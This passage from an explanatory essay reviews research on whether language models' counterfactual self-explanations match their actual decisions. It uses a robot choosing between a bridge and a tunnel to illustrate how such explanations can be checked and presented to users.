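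Even action values don't show what the agent expected to happen. A value of 14 could mean either a 4-step bridge with a 10% risk of damage or a safe 6-step path. *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (2020) proves that if a task has more than one best policy, nobody can reliably work out from the values afterwards which outcome the agent expected. This result also counts against training a separate program to guess an agent's plans from those of earlier agents with similar values. The embedded predictions of Lin and colleagues avoid the problem because the expected outcomes are part of the calculation.

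For other agents, an honest explanation needs different wording, such as "In simulation, the bridge takes 4 steps and the tunnel 8," which implies nothing about what the robot considered. Whether users would notice the difference is also untested.

This failure is easier to miss in language models, because they can give a fluent account of why they didn't choose otherwise. In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) asked models to change an input so that their own answer would change. The models sometimes struggled to do this, and when they produced a new input, their answer to it often didn't match their explanation.

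In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) measured how wrong such accounts are. They gave seven models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, three yes-or-no tasks. One was to judge from a person's age and education whether they earned more than $50,000, and the others concerned house prices and heart disease. Each task had fewer than 2,000 possible cases, so they could record a model's decision on every one and find exactly where it changed. They then asked the model what would have changed its decision and tested its reply in a new conversation.

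| Instruction to the model | Replies that changed the decision (income task) | Replies that gave the smallest possible change (all tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Give any change | 97% | 3% |
| Give the smallest change | 36% | 15% |

Without the instruction to keep changes small, models made much larger changes than necessary. When asked what would make it judge a house to be worth more than $1.5 million, o3 described the largest house in the data 46% of the time. With the instruction, models usually made changes too small to alter their decision. For the robot at the junction, which switches to the tunnel once the risk passes 20%, too large a change would be "I'd have taken the tunnel if damage were certain", which is true but useless. Too small a change would be "I'd have taken it if the risk were 11%", which is false.

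Unstable decisions don't explain the errors. Mayne and colleagues reworded the income task 50 times for one model, Llama 3.3 70B, and 91% of its failed replies failed under every wording.

In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) tested ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families on film reviews and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Each doubling of a model's size raised the share of edits that changed its own decision by about 12 percentage points, but Mayne and colleagues had earlier found no clear link between a model's general ability and its success. Both findings could hold, because Kalyvas and colleagues measured how similar the edited text was to the original, not whether a smaller change would have been enough.

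They also found that an explanation can become more convincing and less accurate at the same time. When they told models to identify the key evidence before editing, the edits more closely matched the evidence people had marked, but fewer of them changed the model's decision.

All three studies used models that are now fairly old, and Mayne's and Kalyvas's tasks had only two possible answers, so the studies are indirect evidence about how a current language-model agent explains not taking some other action. Their method of checking can still be used. If an agent claims that it would have taken the tunnel at a risk of 25%, someone can set the risk to 25% in a new session and see whether it does. If it does, that confirms the claim about behaviour, but it doesn't show that the agent considered the tunnel the first time.

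### Fitting the remedies into one answer

Each remedy makes the answer longer, and brevity was much of the reason for giving a contrastive answer in the first place. The robot could keep its first reply short and let the user open the rest:

"I took the bridge (4 steps, 10% risk of damage) rather than the tunnel (8 steps, no risk). I estimate that the bridge is better by 2 points, with a standard error of 1."

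Below this, the user could change the foil or ask for all the reasons. If the user switched to waiting, the robot would add that waiting carries the same risk as crossing at once. This arrangement adds little work for the user when the robot guesses the foil correctly, and it lets the user correct a wrong guess.

However, people who don't suspect a problem have little reason to open an optional comparison. In the exercise experiment, people who scored high on a test of open-minded thinking learned more from predicted foils than those who scored low, answering 52% of later questions correctly compared with 42%. Optional comparisons may likewise be most helpful to users who already question what they read. A robot that could injure someone on the bridge should therefore mention that risk in its first reply, whichever foil the user has in mind.
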